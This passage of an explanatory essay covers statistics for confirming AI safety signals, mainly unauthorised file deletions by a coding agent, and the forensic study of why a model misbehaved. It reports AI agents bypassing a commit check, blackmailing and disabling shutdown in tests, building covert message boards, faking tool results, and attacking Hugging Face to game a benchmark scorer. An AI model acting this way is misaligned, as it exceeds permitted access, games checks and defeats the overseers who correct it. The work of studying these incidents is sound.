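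With other priors, the disagreement is real. Suppose an engineer gives no special weight to an unchanged rate and uses a common "uninformative" prior, with density proportional to one divided by the rate. After six deletions in 10,000 sessions, she is 98.3% sure that the rate is above 2, which is exactly 1 minus the p-value of 0.017. If she raises the alarm as soon as she is 95% sure, she will raise it at the same moments as the engineer who watches an ordinary 5% test, and will have the same 14.5% chance of a false alarm within 10,000 sessions. She can reply that the 14.5% applies only if the rate is exactly 2, which her prior gives zero probability. Her position is consistent, but it fits software releases poorly, because many of them leave a given failure rate roughly unchanged.

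The Bayesian approach can also be used to set how much evidence a particular decision requires, which the 5% limit does not do. Polson and colleagues give the threshold for the Bayes factor as the prior odds against a problem, multiplied by the harm from a false alarm and divided by the harm from a missed hazard. If one release in 100 doubles the deletion rate and missing it is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 99 / 20, or about 5. The six deletions give a Bayes factor of 8.7, which is above that threshold. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 99, far above 8.7. Outsiders may not share the company's prior or its estimates of harm, so a company that wants to persuade them should report the likelihood ratio separately and let them apply their own prior and estimates.

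## Confirming a finding on new data

The company can avoid most of the dispute over its six deletions by testing one claim on new sessions, under rules it writes down beforehand.

### Why the first sessions cannot count twice

The company is looking at deletions because their count was high, so it can't treat the same high count as a test of whether deletions have increased. Adding new data to the old doesn't solve this. Suppose the company runs 20,000 more sessions and tests the total for all 30,000. At the old rate it would expect 6 deletions, and the probability of 12 or more is 2.0%. But the company already has six, so it needs only six more from sessions in which it expects 4. That happens about 21% of the time if nothing has changed, which makes the real false alarm rate roughly ten times the nominal one. The luck that may have produced the first six deletions has no effect on the new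 sessions, so testing those alone avoids the problem. (If the company had fixed its bet on deletions before the release, it could simply continue the same e-process.)

Kaplan (2026) checked early findings on new data in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He trained a small open model further on subtly harmful medical advice and tested whether its behaviour had changed in unrelated areas. In a first run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the share of acceptable answers fell by about 18 percentage points on self-interest (whether the model turns down extra resources or access) and by about 16 on accepting human oversight. Kaplan wrote new questions for these two because they had moved most. On the new questions, the share fell by 12 points on self-interest (95% interval 8 to 17) and by about 3 on oversight, though the oversight result was not robust.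 The first run had so few questions that chance alone could explain why the drops were smaller the second time, but reporting its figures would have overstated both effects.

Fixes also need to be confirmed on new data. If engineers study 50 failed tasks, change the agent and rerun those tasks, a good score shows only that the agent can now do those 50. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a content-generation system, does not allow the team, once it has seen the formal test set, to tune a later version on it and present the results as independent confirmation.

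### What to fix before the study starts

The company first freezes its case definition. The old records help show which cases are unclear, such as whether a request to "tidy up the project" authorises the agent to delete an unused folder. The definition should also specify how long to wait for reports, since a user may notice a missing file three weeks later. The company might count deletions discovered within 30 days of a session. Waiting can be harmful. In finance, where it can take months to learn whether a transaction was fraudulent, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that the gap between detecting a possible problem and confirming it can reach six months or longer.

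The company then states its hypothesis, for instance that under default settings the new version makes more than 2 unauthorised deletions per 10,000 sessions. It also needs to name the smallest increase that matters. Patra and Jha give the example of a school district that decides, before testing a reading app, the smallest gain that would justify the cost. For the company, even a 10% rise might matter if users could never recover their files. But reliably detecting a rise that small would take about 4 million sessions, so a doubling is a more realistic target.

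### Choosing a comparison

The easiest comparison is with the previous version's records, but it has the weaknesses of any historical baseline. For example, if the company estimated the old rate from 20 deletions in 100,000 sessions, the p-value for nine deletions in 20,000 new sessions is about 4%, compared with 2.1% if the old rate were known exactly.

A concurrent control, such as customers who still use the old version, accounts for changes in logging or workload that affect everyone. But customers who put off upgrading may also be more careful about what they let an agent do. Random assignment removes that difference, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, the company would need about 114,000 sessions of each version, compared with 57,000 of the new version alone if it knew the old rate exactly. The company should assign each user to one version and, as before, count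 at most one deletion per user.

The control should differ from the new system only in the factor being tested. Kaplan's original model refused 87% of clearly harmful requests, and the version trained on harmful advice refused 62%. A third version, trained on correct medical advice, refused 79%. The difference between 87% and 79% was within the noise, but other studies have also found that harmless training can weaken refusals. Kaplan therefore used the third version as his control, which reduced the apparent effect of the harmful content from 25 points to 16. Readings of one unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

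### How many sessions, and when to stop

The table treats the old rate as known and limits the false alarm rate to 2.5%, as in medical trials.

| New sessions | Deletions expected at the old rate | Deletions needed to confirm | False alarm rate | Chance of confirming a doubled rate | Chance of confirming a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% | 55% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 9 | 2.1% | 41% | 85% |
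| 40,000 | 8 | 15 | 1.7% | 63% | 98% |
| 57,000 | 11.4 | 19 | 2.4% | 81% | over 99% |

Results that attract attention tend to be exaggerated, so the first count may overstate the increase. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a large 2015 replication project in psychology, in which the repeated studies found effects about half as large as the originals. The company counted six deletions where two were expected, which is a tripled rate. With half that excess, the rate would only be doubled. If the company plans for a tripled rate, 20,000 sessions will look like enough, but a study of that size would miss a doubled rate more often than it detected one.

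The figure of 57,000 comes from an approximation. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about ½, whatever the expected count. If the company expects m deletions at the old rate and 2m at the doubled rate, the two square roots must be far enough apart to allow for both kinds of error:

2 × (√(2m) − √m) = 1.96 + 0.84

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 2.5% false alarm rate and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. Solving for m gives about 11.4 expected deletions, or 57,000 sessions. The exact probabilities in the table's last row agree closely.

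The plan also needs a stopping rule. With a fixed target of nine deletions in 20,000 sessions, the company can stop as soon as the ninth occurs, even at session 12,000. This does not raise the false alarm rate, because later sessions cannot bring the count back down. But the company can't stop early just because the count looks low.

The e-value rule from the previous section, restarted at 1 and betting on a tripled rate, would need 11 deletions in 20,000 sessions to reach 20, since ten give only 19.8. If the company checked only at the end, it would detect a tripled rate about 65% of the time, compared with 85% for the fixed rule. However, the e-value rule needs only seven deletions if they occur within the first 10,000 sessions, and the company can keep counting past 20,000 if the result is close.

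### When the count falls short

If the company finds seven deletions in 20,000 sessions, it has not confirmed the finding, but it has not shown that the new version is safe either. A version with a doubled deletion rate would produce fewer than the nine deletions needed to confirm the finding 59% of the time.

To rule out a doubling, the company needs a second threshold. At a doubled rate it would expect 8 deletions, and the probability of three or fewer is about 4%. Nine or more deletions would confirm an increase, three or fewer would be good evidence against a doubling, and four to eight would be inconclusive. If the rate has not changed, the study has about a 55% chance of an inconclusive result. With 57,000 sessions, that chance falls to about 15%, because 14 or fewer deletions count against a doubling and only 15 to 18 are inconclusive. Even a company that expects to find no increase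 therefore has a good reason to run the larger study.

Kaplan reports his negative results in a similar way, by giving the largest difference he could not rule out for each. For one modified model, he could conclude that the self-interest score was within 3 points of the control's. For others, he could not rule out a difference of 5 points, so he says only that he detected none.

### Blind grading and a registered plan

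Graders still have to decide which events count, and they should not know which version produced each record, as in the blinded review described earlier. The company can test the blinding by asking them to guess the version. If they are usually right, something in the records reveals it, and the company should report that the blinding failed. Two people should grade some of the records separately to show how often graders using the same definition disagree.

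The company then registers the plan by filing a dated copy where it cannot change it without anyone noticing. Vaccaro recommends recording the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the rules for excluding responses and, if an AI model does the grading, that model's version and instructions. She also asks researchers to disclose their pilot work, because someone who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that gave the expected result.

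Choices of design and analysis can determine an experiment's result. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in model family, question wording, outlier handling and other details. Depending on the version, models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

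A registered plan is most convincing when nobody could have seen the data beforehand. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 models, registered its protocol on 25 March 2026, and ran the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released after that date. For the coding agent, future sessions serve the same purpose. An unread part of the old log would also be valid, but outsiders would have to take the company's word that it was unread.

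The last commitment is to publish the result, whatever it is. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of psychology papers in which the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of standard articles but only 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Some of that gap may exist because researchers submit riskier ideas as Registered Reports, but the gap is too large to ignore. The appendix of *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), an AI paper on how different models represent the world, sets a good example by listing every registered prediction with its outcome, including the failures.

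### How medicines regulators handle a signal

European drug regulators also move a signal through fixed stages. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out who makes each decision and by when.

Whoever detects a signal begins by *validating* it, which means checking that the evidence justifies further analysis. This includes removing duplicate reports, comparing the number of cases with the number of patients exposed, and looking for other explanations and a consistent delay between dose and reaction. If the agency or a national regulator validated the signal, a designated expert or country then has 30 days to *confirm* it. Confirmation means only that the EU's drug-safety committee should look at the signal, and under the guideline it does not imply a causal relationship. The committee sets a priority and, if necessary,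 orders an *assessment*. Manufacturers normally have two months to send more data, and the assessors have another two to evaluate it. The committee may then recommend a new warning, a further study under an agreed protocol, or no action beyond routine monitoring.

In the coding agent example, validation would be reading the six records and removing duplicates. None of the routine stages directly matches the study of new sessions, because assessors review all the available evidence, including the reports that raised the suspicion. The nearest equivalent is the further study that the committee can recommend. The European process therefore separates discovery from testing less than a confirmation study does. This is partly unavoidable, because repeating a rare and severe reaction in new patients may be slow or unethical.

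The European process keeps better records of unconfirmed and refuted signals. If the expert declines to confirm a signal, the reason goes into a shared database. If an assessment fails to establish a causal link, the signal counts as "refuted", which the guideline defines as a judgement "at that point in time". The manufacturer must still list it in its periodic safety report. The agency also publishes a cumulative list of all signals the committee has discussed. An AI company could easily copy this, and outsiders could then see how many suspicions it had examined for each one it announced.

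### When the model changes during the study

A company may update an AI model every few weeks, whereas a drug's active ingredient stays the same throughout a trial. If the company updates the model after 8,000 of 20,000 sessions and combines the results from before and after, it is testing a mixture of two systems. The plan should define what counts as the same version. The company could also keep some users on the version under study until the study ends, if that version is safe enough to keep running.

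A company that builds on another developer's model may not know when that model has been updated. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A model name is therefore not enough to identify the version if the provider can point that name at a newer model.

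When confirming a finding, the model's settings matter as much as its version. One of Kaplan's modified models could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, its self-interest score was about 1 point below the control's, which is indistinguishable from no change. With reasoning off, it scored 30 points below the control. Someone who found the problem with reasoning off and tried to confirm it with reasoning on would have wrongly concluded that it was a false alarm.

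### Many runs of one prompt

AI tests are easy to repeat, so a small set of prompts can produce thousands of results. The company could take the six tasks in which the agent deleted files and run each one again 1,000 times. It would learn how often the agent deletes files in those tasks, but little about how the agent behaves in the rest of its use.

Repeated runs of a prompt add less information the more similar their results are. With m runs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent. If the company runs 100 prompts 50 times each and the correlation is 0.2, this factor is 10.8, so the average of its 5,000 runs is about as precise as the average of 460 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions made the standard error on one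 reading test three times as large.

Repeating a prompt still helps, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where the questions are spread evenly across levels of difficulty, a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires new questions. Running both versions on the same questions also helps, because a hard question usually lowers both scores and so affects the difference less.

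The correlation is hard to know in advance. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that pilot studies for medical trials are usually too small to estimate it well. It adds that the standard correction understates the uncertainty when there are few groups, and many AI test sets draw on only 2 to 10 sources. It is safer to plan for a high correlation and spend the budget on more prompts.

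### Graders that make the same mistakes

Large studies usually rely on an AI model to grade the results, and its errors do not average out, because a model that misclassifies one kind of deletion will do so in every session. Adding a second grader helps less than it seems to. Two graders that each miss 20% of deletions would both miss only 4% if their errors were independent, but they could both miss nearly 20% if they were trained on similar data.

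*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that the usual standard errors, which ignore the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions, were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones in applications that included safety. More data makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around an estimate that the choice of grader may have shifted.

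Kaplan argues that comparing two versions largely avoids the problem, since a grader with the same biases before and after a change will misjudge both equally. This works if the biases are the same, but a new version may describe its actions differently, and a grader that recognised the old version's deletions may miss the new one's. The company should therefore have people check a separate random sample of the grader's decisions for each version. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test of whether a failure rate is below a safety limit when the grader is imperfect. They found that the test performs considerably worse when the grader's error rates have to be estimated than when they are known. For unauthorised deletions, people have to read the flagged sessions anyway, so only the deletions that the grader misses remain a problem.

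### Replication from outside

Independent researchers usually cannot read the company's logs, hold its model fixed or assign its users to versions. They can send the model their own tasks, but deletions are far too rare for them to check the overall rate this way. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model even to distinguish failure rates of 0.4% and 0.9%.

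Outsiders can test a narrower claim. If the company reports that most deletions happened when users asked the agent to free up disk space, researchers can write new tasks of that kind. If the new version deletes something without permission in 10% of them and the old version in 2%, testing each version on about 135 different tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting it would confirm that the agent has become worse at such tasks, but wouldn't show how often users set them.

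Researchers need the company's help to check the overall rate. The company could keep the tested version available, run a plan that the researchers have registered, or let them grade the records under a confidentiality agreement. Kaplan published his code and the score for every answer, and he offers most of the answers to researchers who sign a research-use agreement. A company could do the same with its deletion records after removing customer data.

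## Finding out why the system behaved as it did

Suppose the company runs its study of 57,000 new sessions and finds 23 deletions, more than the 19 its plan required. It can now say that the new version deletes files more often than the old one did, but it still doesn't know why, and the right fix depends on the reason. If the agent reads "tidy up the project" as permission to delete, a rule that makes it ask first will probably be enough. If it deletes files to hide that its work failed, it may look for a way around the rule.

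*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who study this problem, uses the term *model forensics* for investigating why a system behaved as it did. A harmful action counts as *misalignment* if the system knowingly went against the user's intent, and as a *mistake* if it caused harm without realising it. The log entry for a deleted folder looks the same in both cases, so finding more such entries doesn't help to tell them apart.

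Words like "knew" and "motive" have a limited meaning here. The post treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. According to the post, a model may not have coherent motives at all, because one part of its computation could drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of that action.

### How to test an explanation

The post draws on a paper by the same researchers, *Model Incrimination*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They built six environments in which models do something worrying. In each, they read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, to form hypotheses, then tested them by changing the situation. The written reasoning is not enough on its own, because it does not always accurately describe what produced the action.

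*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the second step. When asked about a short function, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, gave the range of returned numbers as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The true range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers, which showed that the misleading names had caused nearly all of the errors.

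The investigator runs 5 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour, at a cost of about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit, because many of the investigator's written explanations probably miss part of the cause. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped an AI agent predict the effect of an edit better than it could from the transcript alone, so for now there is no good substitute for making the edit and running the model again.

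The coding-agent company could test its own explanations in the same way.

| Possible explanation | What to change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes "tidy up" as permission to delete | Name the files it may remove | Other deletions nearly stop |
| The agent deletes files to free disk space | Give it plenty of space | Deletions fall |
| The new default permissions allow more deletions | Run the old version with the new permissions | The old version's rate rises |
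| The agent hides failed work | Set tasks on which its work succeeds | Deletions fall |

Such tests can mislead. If a full disk and a request to tidy up are each enough to make the agent delete files, removing only one of them may change nothing, and the company could wrongly conclude that the one it removed had no effect. An edit may also remove only part of a factor, or change something else as well. For example, the list of permitted files may make the agent more careful about everything.

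In a long session, it is also hard to know where to look for the cause. The post suggests restarting the agent from different points in the transcript. If the agent deletes the folder in 9 of 10 reruns from step 40 but only 1 of 10 from step 30, something between those steps probably made the deletion more likely.

*Model Incrimination* uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence, because nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action. Suppose two tests each give a result that is four times as likely if the agent is short of disk space as if it misread the request. Together, the results favour the disk-space explanation by 16 to 1 if the tests are independent, but the second result adds little or nothing if both tests depend on the same misleading passage of reasoning.

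### A model that avoided the work

In one of the paper's cases, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit the change, which means saving it to the project's history. The check blocks a commit if the code contains a certain kind of error, and the library already contained many of them. Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

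Kimi's reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". That suggested laziness, but Kimi might also have misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the old errors alone. If it was lazy, it should have taken the shortcut less often as the researchers reduced the number of errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood, then when asked about the same situation in the third person, it should sometimes have said that the errors ought to stay, but it never did.

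The first result could mean that Kimi was unwilling to fix the errors or that it was unable to fix so many. The second result shows that Kimi knew what the task required. Together they make a simple misunderstanding unlikely, but it would take more evidence to tell whether Kimi was unwilling or unable.

The researchers then asked whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. If it did, they expected it to hide the shortcut. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, with a narrow option that would miss the shortcut and a broad one that would reveal it. They expected Kimi to choose the narrow option more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors, but it did not.

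They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said they could easily be wrong. Kimi may have recognised the situation as a test or failed to understand what each option would reveal. It may also be willing to cut corners but unwilling to conceal it. The test also yields little data, because only 13% of runs contain a shortcut, or about 39 in 300.

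A positive control would make the absence of a cover-up more informative. The researchers could offer the same choice to a model they had told to hide its shortcuts. If that model also chose the broad review, the test could not detect concealment. Without such a control, the post advises changing one's mind very little when a prediction fails, because the experiment may have been badly designed. That is reasonable, but an investigator who applies the advice only to a favoured explanation can keep believing it however many predictions fail. It is safer to write down beforehand which result would count against each explanation.

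### Alarming behaviour with a less alarming cause

The post lists ten worrying behaviours for which someone later found a benign explanation. In the best-known case, some models facing deletion in tests blackmailed people, which looked like an attempt to survive. The post cites work by Hopman and colleagues on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, in which the prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

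The instruction accounts for most of the blackmail in that test, but the remaining 18% rate is still high. The drop also does not rule out self-preservation as a motive, because an instruction can bring out a tendency that a model already has. In a second study cited in the post, Macar and colleagues tested this motive more directly and found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it then blackmailed anyone.

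In one case, apparent resistance to shutdown was probably caused by unclear instructions. Models solving maths problems sometimes disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, even though their instructions told them not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced this to ambiguity about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown had priority. The behaviour disappeared when the instructions put shutdown first. This result makes a strong survival drive unlikely in that setting and gives developers a simple fix.

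In the third case, the explanation would have been hard to guess from the behaviour. Testers planted false, defamatory stories about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, and the model made up other results instead. It seemed to be deceiving users to protect its maker. Anthropic's investigation found that the model took the stories for a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to hijack a model. It had been trained to ignore such text.

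*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by AISI researchers, had criticised the evidence for AI scheming on similar grounds. It compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argued that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into the animals and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing, and that work on scheming risked the same errors. The blackmail result illustrates this concern, because a transcript of a model threatening an executive is memorable but doesn't show how much one line of the prompt contributed.

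### Whether the list of benign explanations is one-sided

The post says its list is meant to persuade readers that worrying behaviour often has benign causes. It also claims that close investigation has largely produced benign explanations, but it does not count the investigations that ended differently. In one of these, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied systems that gamed its tests instead of doing the tasks. It attributed this to misalignment because the systems were aware that users did not want them to cheat and did it anyway. *Model Incrimination* also reports that such cheating is strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones.

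Even if every entry is correct, the list could still reflect uneven checking. Researchers mostly investigate behaviour that looks bad, so the mistakes they correct are mostly false alarms. They are less likely to find good behaviour with a bad cause, such as a model that follows the rules only because it has recognised a test. Finding such cases would require investigating behaviour that raised no concern.

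Some of the entries also use the word "benign" too loosely. One concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which completed tasks by aggressive methods that users would not have endorsed. Anthropic attributed this to an excessive drive to finish the user's task. That motive isn't hostile, but if the model knew the user would object, its behaviour fits the post's definition of misalignment. Three of the entries, including this one, come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which is a reason to want an outside check.

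The ten cases show that a bad action can have a harmless explanation, but not how often it does. To estimate that, researchers could investigate a random sample of behaviours, both worrying and reassuring, using the same method for each, and publish every result. At the price Karvonen and colleagues report, 1,000 investigations would cost $1,000 to $2,000. Investigating long agent sessions would cost far more, but even a small sample would provide a first estimate.

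### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the largest case so far in which outsiders have tried to find out why AI agents did something harmful. The most detailed public account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It covers a cybersecurity test, so the rates it reports don't apply to ordinary use.

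OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. According to OpenAI's account, as relayed by METR, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal store of software packages, where they were also leaving messages for one another. On 4 July, their heavy use of the store caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and paused some evaluations. It dealt with the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, and on 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July.

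The outage was a signal. As METR describes it, the repair dealt with how the agents had gained access, but not with why they were looking for access and for each other. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some were exchanging messages through the new store.

Because the first message board had been erased, agents in the new test started with an empty store. They soon built another board, so the first was probably not a one-off. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models involved had tended to set up such boards since at least May.

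About 1,200 agents used the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

According to a July report in The Decoder, OpenAI first explained the break-in as an attempt by the agents to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. In August, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

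Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. They hoped to learn how to get past this check from records stored at Hugging Face.

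The agents attacked another company to get around such a check, but OpenAI had not switched one on. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The best evidence against the first explanation is that the agents continued after they could generate the flags, which they would have had little reason to do if they had only wanted the answers. The reasons they gave are less clear. METR had AI analysts tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. When they had to name a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these tags closely and thinks the two motives often overlapped. The first explanation therefore has some support but looks incomplete.

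The difference matters for prevention because better protection for answer keys would do little about agents that can already generate the answers. Removing the impossible tasks, or telling agents exactly how the scoring works, might do more. To find out, someone would have to rerun the test with one of these changes.

In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. None did, although one agent refused to join the attack and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. Agents that knew they were exceeding their task and carried on meet the definition of misalignment,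 so METR's explanation does not make the attack a mistake. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Other explanations remain untested. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in some situations. The agents may therefore have treated requests on the board as instructions. That would help explain why so many joined in so quickly, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the question.

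### Who set the terms

In July, before the investigation began, METR had proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents like this one and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder. Investigators would ask which motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do the work or at least review it.

The inquiry METR carried out was narrower. It agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, six of which resembled questions in its proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out three topics from the proposal:

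- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to address it

These are the questions whose answers would help most in predicting the next incident.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered. The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records METR saw were from 7 July or later, so in effect it investigated one week. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and METR did not examine those later compromises.

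Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents that used the board without attacking anyone. On the third visit, OpenAI provided more transcripts from agents that had used the main board, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. It estimates that the agents in its data produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, so the selection of transcripts is a fairly small concern within that week.

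METR's lack of access to the main model is a bigger limitation. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could read what these agents had written, but it could not give the same model a solvable task and see whether it still cheated. Its account of their motives therefore rests almost entirely on reading what they wrote, which is only the first step of model forensics.

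METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI analysts, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that the other 5% of the agents used. METR found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst to review the case, the second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

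This weakens one of METR's more reassuring findings, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to hide from humans, because a lenient analyst is likely to miss such cases. METR acknowledges this and could not rule out that the analysts lied, though it noticed no lies. A future investigation could plant transcripts with known deception among the real ones and measure how many its analysts catch. It could also have another developer's model read a sample of the transcripts.

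Critics argue that this investigation wasn't independent. OpenAI chose the period, limited the questions and could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a description of the scope and terms. It can also choose not to invite the same people again. Some critics want a law that gives investigators the kind of access US air-accident investigators have whenever there is a serious incident.

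Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, takes a more favourable view in a summary published under the report's title, calling the arrangement "an excellent precedent". METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But it also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions.

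The critics are right about the scope, because OpenAI controlled the questions and METR could disagree with it only on topics OpenAI had agreed to let it examine. METR still showed some independence by contradicting OpenAI's first account of the motive and describing the weaknesses of its own analysis at length. METR does not appear to have published a comparable report on Anthropic's incidents by early October 2026.

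### Records needed to run it again

An investigator can rerun a situation with one feature changed only if someone has saved enough of it to recreate it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats the full message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum to save. The Hugging Face case and the problems with confirming a finding suggest that more should be saved.

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
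|---|---|
| The exact model version, in a form that still runs | METR could not test the main model |
| Instructions, settings and permissions | A change in any of them can change the behaviour |
| The whole transcript, with reasoning and tool results | Many of METR's transcripts had small gaps |
| The files as they were before the action | The agent may have deleted what it was reacting to |
| Replies from outside services and messages from other agents | They may be different the next time |
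| The time of each action | METR had to reconstruct most times to work out who influenced whom |
| A copy of the log that the agent can't alter | At least 96 of METR's transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked |

An exact rerun may be impossible if the agent used live websites or worked with hundreds of other agents. The post suggests that a language model could simulate the missing services. The investigator would then need to check that the agent still shows the original behaviour in the simulation before changing anything.

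A complete record of every session would be expensive and would contain a lot of customers' data. The coding-agent company could instead save a snapshot whenever the agent is about to delete something, and discard it after 30 days unless someone reports a problem. A person would also need to read flagged sessions before any detailed investigation, because most flags would be false and model forensics takes too much work to use on false alarms.

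Containment can destroy the same records. When OpenAI switched to a fresh package store on 6 July, it erased the message board that agents had used until then, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date. A company can copy the old system before wiping it. It can also withdraw a dangerous model from ordinary use but keep a working copy in an isolated environment for investigators to run.

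## Acting before a finding is confirmed

The coding-agent company needs tens of thousands of sessions to confirm its finding and may need months to explain it. The agent keeps running in the meantime, so the company has to decide what to do before it knows whether deletions have increased. It can reasonably restrict the agent even if it thinks the new version is probably no worse than the old one. A restriction that causes little disruption can be worthwhile even when the probability of a problem is far too low to justify announcing one.

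### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, L the harm it would do while a measure is in force, and C the cost of the measure over the same period. If the measure works completely, acting costs C for certain, and not acting costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C / L.

Doctors use the same reasoning when they have to decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic formula for the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. For the company, H is C and B is L − C, so the formula reduces to C / L.

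Suppose that before the release, the company gave a 5% chance that the deletion rate would triple, or odds of 1 to 19, and otherwise expected no change. The six deletions multiply those odds by 13.4, the likelihood ratio for a tripled rate, giving 13.4 to 19, or a probability of about 41%. The company could require the agent to ask before every deletion until the company knows more. If the extra deletions would do 50 times as much harm as this restriction, the company should restrict the agent whenever the probability of a tripled rate is above 1/50, or 2%. It should therefore do so here, even though the finding is more likely to be false than true.

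The company doesn't need to be sure that the harm would be 50 times the cost of the restriction. At a probability of 41%, the restriction is worthwhile if the harm is more than about 2.4 times the cost. It could also be worthwhile with much weaker evidence. If one user's faulty script caused three of the six deletions, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.5 and the probability to about 7%, which is still above the 2% needed if the harm is 50 times the cost.

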